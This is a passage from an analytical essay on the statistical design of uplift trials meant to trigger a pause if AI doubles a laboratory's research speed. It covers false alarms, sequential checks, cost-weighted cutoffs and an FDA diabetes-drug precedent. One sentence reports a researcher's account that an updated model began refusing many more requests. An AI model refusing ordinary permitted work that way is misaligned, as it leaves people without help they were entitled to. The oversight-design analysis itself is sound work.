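A laboratory that releases several models a year would have to repeat the trial, and each repetition could produce a false alarm. If the true speedup stays below the threshold and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent tests is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Over a year, that chance is 18.5% with four tests and 46% with twelve.

To keep the yearly false-alarm rate at 5%, the laboratory would have to lower the rate for each test to about 1.3% with four tests a year, or 0.4% with twelve. At 80% power, each quarterly trial would then need about 1.5 times as many people as a single yearly trial, and each monthly trial nearly twice as many. Over a year, quarterly trials would need roughly six times as many people in total as a single yearly trial, and monthly trials more than twenty times as many.

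This calculation leaves out the benefit of repeated testing. If a doubling in speed lasts, a later test can catch it after an earlier one misses it. Four independent tests with 50% power each would have a 94% chance of detecting it at least once. Detection would take longer on average than with more powerful tests, though, and the delay matters more if the speedup is still rising.

The tests are independent only if each uses new people and new tasks. If the same 35 people are tested every quarter, a group that happens to benefit unusually from AI could cause several false alarms in a row, so repeated alarms would be much weaker evidence than they seemed.

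### Looking at the results early

People running a single trial may also want to check the results as they come in, since a real doubling would be urgent news. If they check four times at equal intervals, using the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors each time, the chance of at least one false positive rises from 5% to 12.6%. This is lower than the 18.5% for four independent tests because each check includes the data from earlier checks.

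Group-sequential limits correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each planned check. With four checks, Pocock's limit is 2.36 standard errors every time, while the O'Brien–Fleming limit starts at 4.05 and falls to 2.86, 2.34 and finally 2.02. To distinguish a 2x speedup from 1.5x with τ at 0.5, a trial would need at most 40 people under Pocock's limits or 34 under O'Brien–Fleming's, compared with the formula's 33.

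The six additional people make an earlier warning more likely. After a quarter of the data, a trial using Pocock's limits would detect a true 2x speedup about one time in five, compared with less than 1% of the time under the O'Brien–Fleming limits. Drug trials often use strict early limits because a premature claim of benefit is hard to take back. For a pause trigger, Pocock's limits seem the better choice, since adding six people is a small burden compared with noticing a doubling several weeks late.

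Both methods require a timetable for the checks, but always-valid intervals let researchers look whenever they like and stop for any reason. A 95% interval of this kind is wide enough to contain the true value at *every* moment from start to finish in 95% of trials. In a common version, the interval extends at least 3.04 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. Guaranteeing 80% power could take up to about 63 people instead of 33, although a trial could often stop sooner if the true speedup were well above 2x.

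This flexibility is most useful when the people running the trial have an interest in the result. A developer that can choose when to stop an ordinary trial can wait until the interval looks reassuring. It would gain much less by waiting if the trial used an always-valid interval, and an outside body could follow the data without agreeing on a schedule. Kelly and colleagues also want stopping rules set in advance, but theirs concern data quality, such as halting a study if dropouts pass a threshold.

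### How far to believe an alarm

The chance that an alarm is right depends partly on how likely a doubling was before the trial. If that probability was 10%, 1,000 trials with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would give 80 true alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of the alarms would be right.

| Probability of a doubling before the trial | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
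| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

Two people can therefore accept the same result and disagree about a pause. Someone who gave a doubling a 1% chance before the trial would still think an alarm was probably false, while someone who started at 50% would still be worried after a reassuring result. A rule that triggers a pause based only on the trial's result avoids this argument when the result arrives, but whoever writes the rule takes a position on it by choosing the error rates.

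A second trial with new participants can remove much of the doubt. If the probability of a real doubling is 64% after the first alarm, a second alarm raises it to 97%. If the second trial raises no alarm, the probability falls to 27%, still well above the original 10%. Requiring two alarms before a pause would miss 36% of true doublings, because each trial has an 80% chance of detecting one. A laboratory could limit the harm by restricting its riskiest work after the first alarm, while the second trial runs.

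Kelly and colleagues' stricter standard of p < 0.005 would also make alarms more believable. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and the same 80% power, an alarm would be right 95% of the time if the prior probability of a doubling is 10%. Keeping that power to distinguish a 2x speedup from a 1.5x speedup would take about 60 people instead of 35.

### Weighing a needless pause against a missed doubling

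The conventional 5% and 80% have no connection with the harm that either error would do. If a missed doubling costs M and a needless pause costs F, in whatever units, pausing has the lower expected cost when

probability that speed has doubled > F / (F + M)

If missing a doubling is as bad as pausing when there isn't one, the laboratory should pause when a doubling is more likely than not. If missing a doubling is 100 times worse, the laboratory should pause at any probability above 1%.

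This can be turned into a cutoff for the trial's estimate. Suppose the true speedup is either 2x, with a prior probability π of 10%, or 1.5x. The cutoff with the lowest expected cost is

log cutoff = log 1.73 + (s²/δ) × log[(1 − π)F / (πM)]

where 1.73x is the midpoint between 1.5x and 2x on the log scale and s is the standard error. The next table compares a standard error of 0.10, which takes 35 people if τ is 0.5, with one of 0.20, which takes nine.

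| Cost of a missed doubling | People | Cutoff | Misses at 2x | False alarms at 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a needless pause | 35 | 1.87x | 25% | 1% |
| | 9 | 2.35x | 79% | 1% |
| 9 times as high | 35 | 1.73x | 7% | 7% |
| | 9 | 1.73x | 24% | 24% |
| 100 times as high | 35 | 1.59x | 1% | 27% |
| | 9 | 1.24x | 1% | 83% |

With nine people, the result would rarely change the decision if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, or if a miss is 100 times worse, because the best cutoff in both cases is so extreme. The laboratory would almost always carry on in the first case and almost always pause in the second. Compared with making the best choice without a trial, a nine-person trial reduces the expected loss by only 8% to 10% in these cases, while a 35-person trial reduces it by about 60%.

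The case for a precautionary cutoff is that a needless pause is easier to correct than a missed doubling. A laboratory that pauses by mistake can run a larger trial and resume. One that misses a real doubling may have built much more capable systems by the time anyone notices, leaving less time to prepare for the next ones. On this view, a ratio of 100 is not excessive and a 27% false-alarm rate is acceptable.

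But with a 27% false-alarm rate and four independent trials a year, a laboratory whose true speedup stayed at 1.5x would have at least one false alarm in 72% of years. At a prior probability of 10%, about seven in ten alarms would be false. Staff and managers would learn to expect false alarms, and a company that had paused needlessly twice might well weaken the rule before a true alarm came. A needless pause could also delay safety research or help a less careful competitor, which would raise F and lower the ratio.

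Nobody can calculate M with any confidence, so the formula will not settle the argument, but people have to state their assumptions to use it. Anyone who defends a cutoff of 1.87x with 35 people and a 10% prior is treating a missed doubling as no worse than a needless pause, and few supporters of a trigger would say they believe that.

### A precedent from diabetes drugs

In 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked drug companies to follow a rule much like the precaution rule. The year before, an analysis of earlier trials had raised concerns that Avandia, a widely used diabetes drug, could increase the risk of heart attacks (Mezher 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). Critics pointed out that the trials had recorded few heart attacks and that the result was barely significant. *Rosiglitazone*, a reanalysis named after the drug's active ingredient,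 supported the concern but concluded that measuring the risk properly would require an extremely large trial.

Under the FDA's guidance, each company developing a new diabetes drug was asked to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease with and without its drug. There were two limits for the upper end of the 95% interval around the risk ratio. Before approval, the upper end had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8 and the drug's benefits justified approval, the company would generally have to run a large trial afterwards to show that it was below 1.3.

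A company could not satisfy these limits by running a small trial and finding nothing. *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* lists underpowered studies among the results that would prevent approval. The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on how many patients have a heart attack or other event. With equal groups, a drug that truly has no effect on risk and 90% power, the number of events required is

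events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (log of the limit)²

This gives about 122 events for the 1.8 limit and 611 for the 1.3 limit. If 3% of patients have an event each year, 611 events take about 20,000 patient-years. The tighter limit needs five times as many events because the difference to detect is smaller, which is also why telling 2x from 1.5x takes many more people than telling 2x from 1x.

Companies did run the large trials. The trial of the drug empagliflozin, described in *Rationale, design, and baseline characteristics of a randomized, placebo-controlled cardiovascular outcome trial*, was designed to test first whether the drug stayed below the 1.3 limit and then whether it reduced risk. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials* finds that trials of the newer diabetes drugs were large enough to detect the 15% to 25% differences that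 occurred in their combined outcome, but not always large enough to detect differences in heart attacks or strokes separately. This supports the idea that a precaution rule encourages large trials, at least when a company needs the result to sell its product.

None of the trials completed under the guidance found an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events, and some found a reduced risk. In October 2018, the FDA asked its advisers to discuss whether each limit was still worthwhile. It withdrew the guidance in March 2020. The draft replacement, FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), recommends minimum amounts of safety data, including 4,000 patient-years on the drug and at least 600 patients with established cardiovascular disease. According to AJMC, a medical news outlet, the draft no longer recommends that every company rule out a specific degree of risk. The FDA's advisers had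 wanted the need for later trials to depend on warning signs from a drug's development.

For a decade, companies had to run expensive trials to prove the safety of drugs that turned out to be safe. The trials also found unexpected benefits, and the FDA relaxed the rule only after they had supplied the evidence for doing so. These cases could be counted as false alarms, but the results cannot show whether the rule was needed, because companies may have abandoned riskier drugs before reaching that stage.

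A trigger for AI could use two limits in the same way. Suppose the true speedup is 1.5x and τ is 0.5. A trial of about eight people would have an 80% chance of ruling out 3x, and that result could allow the developer to start using a new model internally. The developer would then have a fixed period to rule out 2x, which takes about 35 people for the same chance of success. It would need little evidence at the start but could not rely on an imprecise trial indefinitely.

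The comparison is weaker in one respect, because AI models change every few months and people change how they use them. A developer would therefore have to earn its clearance repeatedly, whereas one large trial can settle the question for a drug, whose effect on the heart stays much the same for years.

### Finding the people and the time

Recruiting specialists is so expensive that one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied law students instead of practising lawyers. A laboratory whose trigger concerns its own research would have to recruit participants from its own staff.

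Testing a large share of a small staff gives a more precise estimate of the staff's average, because the people left out can change that average only so much. If a laboratory chooses participants at random from its 100 researchers, the τ² part of the variance shrinks by the fraction who take part. Telling 2x from 1.5x would then take about 29 people instead of 35 with eight tasks per condition, and about 80 instead of 99 with one long task per condition.

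If AI doubles speed, a participant who spends two hours on each of eight tasks without it loses eight hours of working time. For 35 people, that is 280 hours, or seven working weeks for one person. If each participant instead does one task that takes a week without AI, 99 people lose about 20 hours each, roughly a working year in total. A large laboratory could spare either amount of time, and would lose far more from a needless pause. Persuading people to work without AI may be harder than paying for their time.

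METR planned its first trial to take one or two months, with at least 20 hours of work from each developer. Sixteen two-hour tasks would fit into an intensive week if people set aside their other work. But the model may change even during a short trial. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that, after an update, the model the researcher's team was using began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues suggest that AI developers guarantee access to a fixed version throughout a study, which a laboratory testing its own model could easily do.

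If a trial tests a single fixed version of the model, its result will lag behind the newest one. Suppose new models raise the typical speedup steadily from 1.5x to 2x over six months. A trial that starts three months in, with the newest model at that point, and reports at the end of the six months will measure about 1.73x when the latest model gives 2x. Whoever drafts the trigger could lower the cutoff to match the recent rate of improvement, or require the laboratory to keep using the tested model until it has results for the next one.

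In their 2026 guidance on uplift studies, Kelly and colleagues recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when a field has no benchmarks. Given the spread of task times in Google's trial, that is a speedup of 1.23x to 1.32x, and a trial comparing two separate groups at p < 0.005 would need about 330 to 590 people to detect it. A 2x trigger already specifies a larger effect to plan for, which justifies a much smaller trial. But Kelly and colleagues also warn that testing whether AI helps one group more than another takes about four times as many people, so a trial that had to show whether senior researchers gained more than junior ones would need about 140 people instead of 35.

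Kelly and colleagues recommend that the main analysis compare people by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they followed the instructions, with a separate estimate for those who did. They also want researchers to publish the plan and the primary outcome before collecting data, which would keep a developer from picking a convenient analysis afterwards. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following their guidelines improves studies.

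Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy decisions should not rest on any single study. One researcher they interviewed suggested that companies could gather more evidence by randomizing who gets new tools first, since they often release them in stages anyway. A laboratory could do this with each new internal model and compare staff who have access with those still waiting. Like METR's pilot with two models, this would measure the gain over the previous model instead of over no AI.
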